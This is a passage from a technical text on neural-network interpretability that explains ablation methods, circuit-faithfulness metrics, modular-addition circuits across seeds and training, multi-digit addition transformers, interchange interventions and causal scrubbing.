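For mean ablation, one needs the minus neuron's average. The difference $x_0-x_1$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt2$. Replacing the negative values of such a variable with zero leaves an average of its standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the neuron's mean is

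$$\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\approx0.564$$

If $x_0$ is larger, the plus neuron is at zero, 0.564 beats it, and the network is right every time. If $x_1$ is larger, the network is right only when the plus neuron exceeds 0.564. That value is about 0.399 standard deviations of the difference, and a Gaussian variable falls within 0.399 standard deviations of its mean 31.0% of the time. So the network is right on 69.0% of these pairs, and its overall accuracy is

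$$\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0.690)\approx84.5\%$$

With a value resampled from another random input, the replacement is 0 half the time and positive half the time, whatever the current input. This gives four equally likely cases:

| Current input | Accuracy if the resampled value is 0 | Accuracy if it is positive |
|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ larger | 50% (a tie) | 100% |
| $x_1$ larger | 100% | 50% |

In the bottom right case, the two differences are independent and come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be larger. The average across the four cases is 75%.

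The neuron's role is the same in all three experiments. The results differ because a positive replacement value pushes the network toward answer 1. Zero has no such effect, so the network has no basis for choosing an answer when the plus neuron is inactive. A constant of 0.564 makes answer 1 a sensible default in those cases, but it also outweighs the plus neuron when $x_1$ is only slightly larger. Accuracy rises to 99.7% with a constant of 0.01, which rarely outweighs the plus neuron, and falls to 50% with a huge constant, which always does.

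The result also depends on which pairs researchers test and when they ablate the neuron. If they test only pairs with a larger $x_1$, zero ablation leaves accuracy at 100% and the minus neuron looks useless, while mean ablation lowers accuracy to 69%. If they set the minus neuron to zero after both steps instead of only the last, the network also loses any negative first number, and its accuracy over all pairs is 68.75%.

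The network has only two neurons, so removing one leaves only the other, and these figures also measure whether the plus neuron is sufficient. Chance is 50%. On the scale from 0 to 1, the plus neuron alone scores 0.5 with zero ablation and 0.69 with mean ablation.

### The case for optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson argued that the right replacement value for measuring a part's importance is the least damaging one that contains no information about the current input. Their reason is that importance should be measured by how well the network could have done without the part.

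*Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways that replacing a part's value can do damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the part supplied. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes later layers treat the input as a different one or puts them in a state they never encountered in training. An appendix gives the example of a network that relies on one part to tell two inputs apart. Without that part's information, a sensible network would give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of about 0.69. If researchers instead insert the part's value from the other input, the network is certain of the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite.

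Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss. No other replacement that ignores the current input increases the loss less, because every such replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants. The loss from a random choice is the average of the losses from those constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best one.

In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by the same kind of gradual optimisation used in training. They tried this on GPT-2 small with the Mary and John task, known as indirect object identification (IOI). For the median part, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. If they are right, most of the damage that the older methods measured came from spoofing.

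The best constant depends on the measure. In the two-neuron network, the mean, 0.564, minimises the squared error in the logits because the logits depend linearly on the neuron. Li and Janson compare the probabilities that the logits imply, using KL divergence, a standard distance. By that measure the best constant is about 0.44, which gives 88% accuracy. No constant is best for accuracy, because lowering any positive constant towards zero keeps bringing accuracy closer to 100%.

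Measured by accuracy, then, the minus neuron hardly matters. This is true in Li and Janson's sense, because the plus neuron alone shows which number is larger. But it describes the intact network badly, since the minus neuron determines half of all answers there. Li and Janson concede that their method may activate mechanisms the network was not using. They think a network is unlikely to have many spare mechanisms for a complex task, because redundancy is wasteful. That argument is weaker for toy models, because their tasks are simple.

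### States the network never enters

In the intact hand-built network, exactly one of the two final neurons is positive unless the inputs tie. Zero ablation leaves both at zero whenever $x_0$ is larger, and mean ablation leaves both positive whenever $x_1$ is larger. Resampling produces one of these abnormal states half the time. All the wrong answers and guesses in the three experiments come from these states.

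It is hard to intervene on a network without putting it into abnormal states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's normal states fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point at distance $r\sqrt2$ from the centre, outside the disc. The same problem arises for every shape except a box lined up with the axes. Grant and colleagues also found abnormal states when they applied three common intervention methods to real networks.

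An abnormal state can be harmless. The hand-built network's output depends only on the difference between its final neurons, so the impossible state (3, 2) gives the same logits as the normal state (1, 0). But an abnormal state can also activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. The network may then give the answer the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to the explanation. Grant and colleagues add that whether a state is harmful depends on the claim under test.

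The appendix to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* replies that a neuron's value is usually almost fixed by the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any internal change produces a combination of values the network has never produced before. Forbidding such combinations would rule out almost all ablation. On this view, an ablation should be judged by whether the new value gives later steps false information. In a toy model, researchers can check whether a combination is abnormal by recording the normal states, and can check its effect on later steps by following it through the remaining weights.

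### Backups and counterweights

Backup parts, like the two copies of $X$ in the earlier example, can hide the damage from an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the IOI circuit, where three attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. The right name's logit is on average 2.57 higher than the wrong one's. Ablating all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

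To address this, Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact network and once with the name movers already removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, this method scores 0.941 at finding the known backups, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking from the intact network alone. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage instead of the name movers, the score fell to 0.40, so the method detects backups for the name movers and not a general reaction to damage.

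Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backup parts stay inactive until another part breaks. They think many of these parts are counterweights, constantly opposing the main part. Removing the main part removes what they were opposing, which looks like a repair.

A single ablation can't distinguish a part that switches on only after a loss from a counterweight, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the replacement value in steps. They had language models judge statements true or false. At a dose of 1, the main part keeps its own activation. At −1, it gets the activation from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at 0, it gets the midpoint of the two. As the dose falls from 1, the contribution of a part that switches on only after a loss should stay flat and then rise, while a counterweight's should follow a straight line.

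They found reliable slopes in 68 of the 81 downstream parts they tested, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two held-out doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads within reach of the intervention followed the pattern, all of them counterweights. This is good evidence that much apparent repair is already under way before the ablation. However, 13 of the 81 parts remain unexplained, and the linear fit holds only within the normal range of activations.

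### Comparing with other parts

Almost any network gets worse if one removes enough of it, so a drop in accuracy means little without a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the comparison into their definition:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without random parts}-\text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact network}}$$

The random parts match the circuit in number and type, so a set of attention heads is compared with other sets of attention heads. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), median IOI accuracy was 0.52 after removing the circuit and 0.98 after removing the same number of random edges. One random set could be unusually harmless, so it is better to draw many. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) draws 100 random sets for each of its 75 circuits, and removing the circuit always does more damage than removing any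 of its random sets.

However, removing random parts is a weak comparison. Li and Subramani also compared each task's circuit with the circuits for five other tasks. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and layers, using a standard search method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. These circuits contained parts that the models need for nearly everything. In a toy model with a single task, a comparable control is to remove parts that the explanation assigns to a different step and check that the damage differs in the predicted way. The two-neuron network is too small for this control to be very informative. Ablating its plus neuron gives the same overall accuracies as ablating its minus neuron, because the two are symmetric.

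*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test. If a circuit is solely responsible for the network's performance on a task, removing it should leave scores on individual inputs that are statistically independent of the intact network's scores. Only one of four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers passed this test.

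### How scores depend on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept published circuits fixed and varied the details of the test. The IOI circuit's score of 87% came from mean ablation of whole attention heads at particular word positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores were substantially higher, with a median well over 100%. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every position rather than at particular ones.

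The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. The original method averaged the right name's lead over all prompts and then computed a percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives higher scores. Suppose the whole network's leads on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The average leads are equal, so the circuit scores 100% by the first method. By the second, it scores 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Neither figure shows that the circuit's lead differs from the network's on both prompts. Miller and colleagues found a few real prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and they recommend reporting the spread and the worst cases as well as the average.

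No single ablation score is the true one, because the result depends on what replaces the removed value. For example, one tiny transformer, whose weights came from a known program, outputs at each position the proportion of letters so far that are x. One of its edges carries only the position, so its value at a given position is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, which makes the edge seem essential, while resampling substitutes the identical value from another input, which makes it seem irrelevant. Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

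Ablation results can still depend on the replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* finds its circuits using matched resampling. When they are tested with mean ablation on a code-documentation completion task, two of them score 0.00, while a third still scores 0.92. But Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. Repeating an ablation with a second replacement value takes little extra work, and a result that holds with both values is much easier to believe.

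### Whether a circuit makes the same mistakes

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits account for a model's wrong answers. They divided prompts into those the intact model gets right and those it gets wrong, then measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model in each group. On the prompts the model gets wrong, a circuit matches the model only if it gives the same wrong answer.

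GPT-2 small made 884 mistakes on 100,000 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. With mean ablation, the hand-derived circuit and three kinds of automatically discovered circuit agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The hand-derived circuit scored 0.956 on the usual scale but reproduced only 15.2% of the mistakes. Ordinary scores barely reflect these failures because the model's mistakes are rare. A program that always named the right person would reproduce none of the model's mistakes, yet it would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts, slightly more than the hand-derived circuit does.

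The replacement value matters here as well:

| Ablation of everything outside the hand-derived IOI circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 100.0% | 10.0% |

Optimal ablation gives the best agreement on correct answers and the worst on mistakes. Its constants are chosen to bring the circuit as close as possible to the model, and with so few mistakes in the data, matching the model on correct answers is almost enough to do that.

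The gap may arise because mistakes are close calls, which any small disturbance could flip. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each mistake with a correct answer that was equally close. With mean ablation, the hand-derived circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the mistakes. In some other tasks, though, the pairing removed much of the gap. One automatically discovered circuit for the code documentation task showed no such gap, reproducing 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its correct answers.

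Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads missing from the IOI circuit that they could restore at particular word positions, and settled on 63 additions. They tested the circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model had answered incorrectly. With the additions, the share of these mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

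Adding parts tends to bring any circuit closer to the full model, so the researchers also tried random additions of the same kind. These reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the mistakes. Biasing the circuit's output toward the wrong name, by enough to lose the same number of correct answers, reproduced 20.4%. The chosen heads therefore contribute something more specific than extra size or a general bias.

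Part of what the original circuit lacked was information about the object in the sentence. The extended circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original had missed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what the restored heads read from the object's position with the value for "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of those 137 prompts. The original explanation covers how the model tracks names, but not how the object affects the answer, such as whether John gave Mary a snack or a bone.

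Zhang and colleagues traced these errors in only one circuit, and they consider reproducing errors necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. The test is easy to run on a toy model, where the right answer is known for every input. It can't be used on a network that makes no mistakes, such as the hand-built one, so researchers have to compare the logits there instead.

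## Checking an explanation across seeds and during training

A pattern in one network's weights may be an accident of its random starting point. Suppose an explanation fits a share $s$ of all the networks that a training recipe produces. The chance that it fits $n$ networks picked at random is then $s^n$. If the share were 55%, five successes out of five would happen 5% of the time. To rule out a share of 95% by the same standard, a researcher needs 59 successes in a row. The network that inspired the explanation shouldn't count, because the researcher built the explanation to fit it.

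The seed is the easiest thing to vary, and in many set-ups changing it also changes the choice of training examples. A researcher can also change the network's size, its architecture, or training settings such as the amount of data. Before retraining, it helps to write down what must stay the same for the explanation to hold and what can change.

The account in which a network adds modulo 113 on circles requires a few frequencies, the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$ just before the output, and output weights that compare them with each candidate answer. It doesn't specify which neurons carry out the computation, and it implies that the frequencies should differ between seeds. Relabeling every number $a$ as $ma$ modulo 113, for any $m$ from 1 to 112, keeps correct sums correct, but a circle of frequency $k$ in the new labels has frequency $mk$ in the old ones. No frequency is therefore better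 than any other, so the ones a network uses must depend on its random starting weights. In the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained to add modulo 59, the frequencies were spread roughly evenly over the possible values.

### The evidence from one network

Nanda and colleagues first looked for repeating patterns in a single network using a Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a list of numbers contains. There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, since $k$ and $113-k$ give the same cosine. The embedding contained noticeable amounts of six, and later parts of the network used five of those, which the team called the key frequencies. Attention and neuron activations also varied periodically with the inputs $a$ and $b$. When the team broke the logits down into products of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$, only 20 products were sizeable, four for each key frequency.

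As the team said, this evidence is only suggestive, because several methods could produce periodic activations. The explanation also predicts exact formulas, which the team tested using variance explained, the share of a quantity's variation that a formula reproduces. A score of 100% is a perfect match, and 0% is no better than always guessing the average.

If the explanation is right, the weights from neurons to logits should consist of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. These patterns left a remainder of less than 0.55% of the weights' overall size. Each pattern corresponds to one weighted combination of the neurons. For the cosine at frequency 14, that combination was 44.6 times the product of the cosines of the two inputs' angles, minus 43.6 times the product of their sines, plus smaller terms. If 44.6 and 43.6 were equal, the two main terms would make an exact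 multiple of $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$. The single term $44.1\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$ explained 93.2% of the combination's variance, and the corresponding terms for the other nine patterns explained between 93.5% and 98.2%. For the logits themselves, the team fitted one coefficient per key frequency to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and explained 95% of the variance. This test is demanding because it uses only five fitted numbers for about 1.4 million logits.

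The fit was looser for individual neurons. A formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, and less in the other 79.

Finally, the team altered the network and measured the loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten predicted combinations of neurons | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ |
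| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | $7.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| Remove the ten predicted combinations of neurons | 5.27 |

Giving every answer the same probability would produce a loss of $\ln 113\approx4.73$, so the last network is worse than guessing. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did not raise it.

The contrast between key and other frequencies is the best evidence here, because the other 51 act as controls. The improvements in loss are less impressive than they look, because the starting loss is so small that cutting it by 70% changes no answers. In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues use the same reasoning to disregard the loss nearly quadrupling when they remove a connection that bypasses the neurons.

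### Other seeds and settings

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more seeds:

| Seed | Key frequencies | Loss | Loss without key frequencies | Loss without all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ | 6.5 | $5.7\times10^{-8}$ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ | 11 | $6.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ | 6.7 | $5.5\times10^{-8}$ |
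| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | $2.3\times10^{-7}$ | 6.8 | $6.0\times10^{-8}$ |

The frequencies change from network to network, but everything else stays the same, as the explanation requires. The predicted cosine and sine terms explained between 92.7% and 99.3% of the variance in these networks.

The team also varied the amount of data, the number of layers, the modulus and the regularisation (any training technique that discourages complicated solutions). They usually used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. They concluded that every network that trained with weight decay and generalised correctly used some variation of the circle method.

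The team's table supports a more cautious conclusion. One network, trained on 80% of the sums, answered more than 99.95% of test questions correctly, but the formula explained only 63.9% of the variance in its logits. For three networks trained with dropout, which switched off a random fifth of the neurons at each step, the figure was 71% to 74%. The team suspected that these three had not trained for long enough. By the 85% threshold that the team used for neurons, the account fits 22 of the 27 networks in the table, which is still a good result.

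Grokking seems to make little difference to the solution a network learns. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compared networks that grokked modular addition with networks that learned it steadily, and found that both learn the same kind of frequencies. A measure of how strongly neurons concentrate on a few frequencies averaged 0.43 for the networks that grokked and 0.53 for those that learned steadily.

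A network's size can matter a great deal, though. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained networks to add modulo 17 with an embedding of only two numbers per symbol, which leaves room for a single circle. Muşat trained 100 networks from different seeds at each of several weight decay strengths. Depending on the strength, the embeddings formed a circle in 0, 1, 12 or 18 of the 100 networks, and many of the others formed more or less perfect grids. At the strength that produced 18 circles, the networks with circles averaged 60.4% accuracy on unseen sums, compared with 46.7% for the rest. A researcher who studied only one of those 18 could easily have mistaken the circle for the normal result.

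### Following the circuit through training

To test whether the circle method builds up gradually, Nanda and colleagues turned their ablations into two measurements and applied them to copies of the network saved during training.

- Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the 20 products of waves at the key frequencies. It is low once the circle method works, even if other parts of the network are still adding noise.
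- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. A memorised table of answers has no reason to favour five particular frequencies, so the deletion should barely affect a network that memorises, and it should ruin one that adds on circles.

In the main network they reveal three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training examples.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
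|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed while the network shifted from memorised answers to the circle method. The sudden improvement came later, when weight decay removed the interfering memorised answers. In a typical run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose and the network never generalised. The four extra seeds went through the same phases in the same order. All five networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

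These measures depend on the network's key frequencies, so a researcher can calculate them only after figuring out how the finished network works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as the typical approach and grokking as its most complete demonstration. Nanda and colleagues mention that computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest would partly avoid the problem. They concede that they cannot predict when the sudden improvement will happen.

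The measures also don't explain why training produces circles. Muşat considers the circles a high-level description and proposes that they form because training pulls together pairs of numbers with the same sum, pushes apart pairs with different sums, and aligns pairs along rays from the centre. To test this, Muşat simulated particles that move under only these forces. At one setting, 17 of 100 simulations produced circles, close to the 18 of 100 trained networks that did. But the strength of the aligning force was adjustable, and doubling it raised the count to 56, so the match in numbers is weaker evidence than the match in shapes.

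Researchers still disagree about why a network learns some frequencies rather than others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a "lottery ticket" explanation, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies an early advantage. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that existing theory of how frequencies compete starts by splitting the weights into frequencies, and so assumes part of what it should explain.

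*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) places the method's origin earlier than the three phases might suggest. It studied networks trained on data with so many wrong answers that the networks never generalised and got only 0.40% of sums right. Each neuron's weights still formed waves, and the positions of their peaks were related in the way that addition requires. Idealised networks built from those positions were 95.8% accurate. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. That may go too far, since the researcher supplied the clean waves in the idealised networks. But the experiment shows that the weights contain most of the information needed for the method well before the network can use it.

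### A recurrent network on the same task

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, tested whether the circle account carries over from the transformer to a recurrent network with 256 hidden tanh neurons. The network read $a$, $b$ and an equals sign one at a time and, like the transformer, trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The account's claims about frequencies and output weights can carry over to this network, but any claims about attention heads cannot, because it has none.

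Those claims held up well. The embedding, every hidden state and the output weights all used the same six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54). The output weights needed only 12 independent patterns, two per frequency, and removing them reduced the network's performance to chance. When Rangamani fitted $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ to the matching combinations of final hidden neurons, the relative errors were between 0.3% and 1.7%.

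Removing any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing them one after another had a very different effect:

| Frequencies removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 87.3% | 28.3% | 6.2% | 0.885% |

The last figure is chance, 1 in 113. The account predicts this kind of decline, because every frequency raises the correct answer's logit and the remaining ones can usually keep it above the others. The decline doesn't contradict the transformer result, where removing one key frequency hurt performance, because that experiment measured loss, which can rise a long way before the highest logit changes.

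Rangamani also found the same structure in other training runs and with up to 70% of the data. Each time, there were six to eight frequencies, with two patterns per frequency. Rangamani calls the result a complete description of how the network solves the task, but it shows only that the cosine of the sum is present in the final state, not how tanh neurons produce it from the two separate inputs. The original account of the transformer has the same gap. Rangamani also could not match individual patterns to individual frequencies in the middle layers.

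### Addition and subtraction with many digits

Ordinary addition poses a different problem for a transformer. The model writes the answer from left to right, but the first digit may depend on a carry that starts in the rightmost column.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. They found that it works out a typical answer digit from the pair of digits in the same column and the two pairs to its right. From this they predicted that it would fail when a carry has to travel further. Nobody had observed this failure before experiments confirmed it, so it supports the explanation much better than another good fit would. The network could add 45 + 55 but was unreliable on 445 + 555. A second network, with a new seed, a different training method and a different answer format, had the same weakness.

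Failures on long carries are easy to miss because the cases are rare. A random pair of digits sums to 9 one time in ten, so four such pairs in a row, in a given place, turn up once in 10,000 sums. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers on problems of 5 to 15 digits. They altered 60% of the training data to include more hard cases, such as long carries and negative answers. Of these networks, 29 made fewer than 10 mistakes per million questions, while a one-layer network like the earlier one made 12,621.

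Their explanation gives each pair of digits a carry status. It is 1 if the pair sums to 10 or more, 0 if it sums to 8 or less, and U, for uncertain, if it sums to exactly 9. The network resolves each U from the status of the next pair to the right. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens both sum to 9, so both are U. The units sum to 13, which resolves the tens and then the hundreds to 1, so the answer must start with 1. The network then adds the resolved carry from the right to each digit sum and keeps the last digit, which gives 1003. Subtraction works similarly with borrowing, but the network must also determine the answer's sign.

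Quirke and colleagues searched each network for this method automatically by looking for suitable nodes, each usually an attention head or a layer of neurons at one position in the text. A node had to attend to the right digits and come early enough for later steps to use its result, and ablating it had to cause the predicted mistakes. All 27 accurate networks that do addition, or both operations, contained every required sub-task in a workable order. The researchers call this shared structure a circuit skeleton. The heads that carried out each sub-task differed between networks, as did the number of spare components. Some networks also computed a simple yes-or-no carry that the method doesn't need.

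The 27 networks are only partly independent of one another, because all 46 came from four seeds, combined with different sizes, tasks and training lengths, and some started from the weights of a trained addition network. The results are good evidence that the skeleton holds across sizes, but weaker evidence that it holds across seeds. The seed can greatly affect accuracy in this setting. Two six-digit subtraction networks that differed only in their seeds made 2 and 3,889 mistakes per million. Only two of the seven networks trained on subtraction alone met the accuracy standard, so most of the evidence about subtraction comes from networks that also add.

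Quirke and colleagues ran more detailed tests on a few networks. In four of them, they swapped in activations from another problem so that only the carry deciding a particular digit changed. This changed only that digit, while control swaps that left the carry the same did not change it. In a five-digit addition network, they kept 48 of 152 nodes and replaced the rest with their average activations. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept a random set of 48 nodes. Under resampling, a harsher test, the network retained 62% with the 48 chosen nodes.

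The same test exposed a gap in the explanation of networks that both add and subtract. In a six-digit network, the chosen nodes retained 89% of the accuracy on addition but only about half on subtractions with positive answers and 37% on those with negative answers. The search had missed attention heads that deliver the borrow because these heads can substitute for one another. Restoring about ten nodes brought subtraction back to at least 94%, whereas restoring randomly chosen nodes made little difference until there were about 80 of them. Each of these results comes from a single seed per network design.

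### Reporting the share that fits

Yip and colleagues give an unusually full report of how often an explanation fits. Their account of the ReLU layer requires each neuron to have the same main frequency in its input and output weights. It also requires the phase of the output wave, which fixes where its peaks fall, to be double the phase of the input wave, and the phases of different neurons to be spread evenly round the circle. They checked these requirements on all 151 seeds:

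| Requirement | Networks that meet it |
|---|---|
| Frequencies match in every neuron | 100 of 151 |
| Frequencies match in all but 1 to 9 neurons | 27 of 151 |
| Phases double at every key frequency | 78 of the 100 |
| Phases spread roughly evenly | 54 of the 100 |

Yip and colleagues also measured how closely the neurons' combined output matches the predicted curve. The error was below 10% for 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency, and they concluded that the explanation holds in most trained networks. But these combinations come only from the 100 networks that passed the first check. Of all 151 networks, 52% pass both the frequency and doubling checks, and 36% pass both the frequency and spread checks. Readers can calculate these shares and decide how strict to be because the paper reports the count at each stage.

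The seeds that an explanation doesn't fit deserve as much attention as the share that it does. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied 100 networks that combined reorderings of five objects. Their explanation fit about half of the networks, and they examined the rest. In one group of failures, a set of numbers that should have been the same throughout a circuit varied. These networks had higher loss and larger weights than those where the set was constant, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. Another group lacked some of the neurons that the explanation requires.

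When an explanation fits the networks from some seeds but not others, researchers can compare the two groups' loss and weight size, since training with weight decay pushes both down. If the networks that don't fit are worse on both, the explanation may still describe what the training setup produces when training goes well. If they are just as good, they probably use another method, and the researcher has to narrow the claim or explain that method too.

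## Swapping activations to test each step of an explanation

Researchers can test what a part of a network computes by swapping its activations between inputs, whereas removing the part can show only that it matters. If a neuron only records whether a number is greater than 3, replacing its activation for 8 with its activation for 5 should not change the output. Replacing it with the activation for 1 should make later steps behave as though the number were 3 or less. An explanation of a whole network implies many such predictions, some that the output will change and some that it won't.

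### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of swap an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations of one part. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, replaces that part's activations with the recorded ones, and checks whether the output matches the explanation's prediction.

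Geiger and colleagues hand-built a network for an example task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does, and false if only one matches. The network follows the three steps of the explanation: it compares the shapes in the first pair, compares the shapes in the second pair, then compares the two results. Its first hidden layer has four neurons for each pair.

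Suppose the base input is pentagon, pentagon and triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is false. The researcher now overwrites the four neurons for the second pair:

| Source input | Second pair in the source | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| square, pentagon and triangle, triangle | Match | Changes to true |
| square, pentagon and pentagon, square | No match | Stays false |

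In the first swap, the source input's answer is also false, because only one of its pairs matches. The explanation therefore predicts that combining two runs whose answers are both false will give true, which nobody could guess from the answers alone. The second swap changes the four neurons' activations, but the new ones still stand for "no match", so the output should stay the same.

Geiger and colleagues checked every possible swap in this network, including all 531,441 combinations of a base input and a separate source for each pair. The network always behaved as predicted. Trained networks rarely do this well, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

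The choice of which part to swap matters. If all the information that reaches the output passes through a layer, overwriting the whole layer produces the source input's answer, so any accurate network passes that test regardless of how it computes the answer.

Causal abstraction, the general theory behind these tests, treats the network and the explanation as causal models, each a set of variables with rules for how they affect one another. The explanation is an abstraction of the network if two procedures give the same result: intervening on the network and then translating the outcome into the explanation's terms, and translating the intervention first and then carrying it out in the explanation. To get from the network to the explanation, researchers ignore some neurons, group others into a single variable, and group many activations into a single value, such as "match". A variable can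 also be spread across neurons that serve several purposes. Researchers can't tell from the raw weights of a network trained on the shapes task whether it uses the three steps, but they could find a rotation of its hidden coordinates under which it does. Geiger and colleagues show that the theory covers many existing methods, including ablation, and can be used to measure how closely an imperfect explanation fits.

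### Causal scrubbing step by step

An explanation could pass a few hand-picked swap tests even if much of it were wrong. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test a whole explanation at once. The method makes as many swaps as possible in the same run, using only swaps that should do no harm if the explanation is right, and measures how much worse the network performs.

Take a network that reads three numbers and answers yes if either of the first two is greater than 3. In the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two results. The third number and part C are irrelevant. The procedure is:

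1. Draw the explanation as a graph. Here "first number above 3" and "second number above 3" both have arrows to "either above 3".
2. Map each node of the graph to a part of the network. Any part without a node, such as C, counts as irrelevant.
3. Pick a random reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and keep its correct answer, yes.
4. Work backwards from the output. For each part with a node, pick a random input from the data that gives that node the same value, and use this new input to decide what may feed into the part. For anything irrelevant, use a random input.
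5. Run the network with the resulting activations and compute the loss against the reference input's correct answer. Repeat for many reference inputs and take the average.

In the example, D has to stand for yes, so the test might pick (8, 0, 4). It then needs an input for A whose first number is above 3, as 8 is, and might pick (9, 1, 2). It also needs an input for B whose second number is not above 3, as 0 is not, and might pick (2, 3, 8). A now works from a 9 and B from a 3, while C gets its activation from an unrelated input. The second and third numbers that reach A also come from a random input because, according to the explanation, A doesn't use them.

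The second number in the reference input was 6, so B has changed from yes to no. This is consistent with the explanation, under which only the combined result matters after D. If the network were more confident when both numbers are above 3, the change would affect its output and show up in the loss.

Causal scrubbing needs different inputs for different routes through the network, so it treats the network as a tree with a separate input at the end of each branch. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the explanation. Causal scrubbing uses resample ablation because it tests the claim that a part carries no relevant information, not that the network could do without it.

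The usual score is loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{intact}}}\times100\%$$

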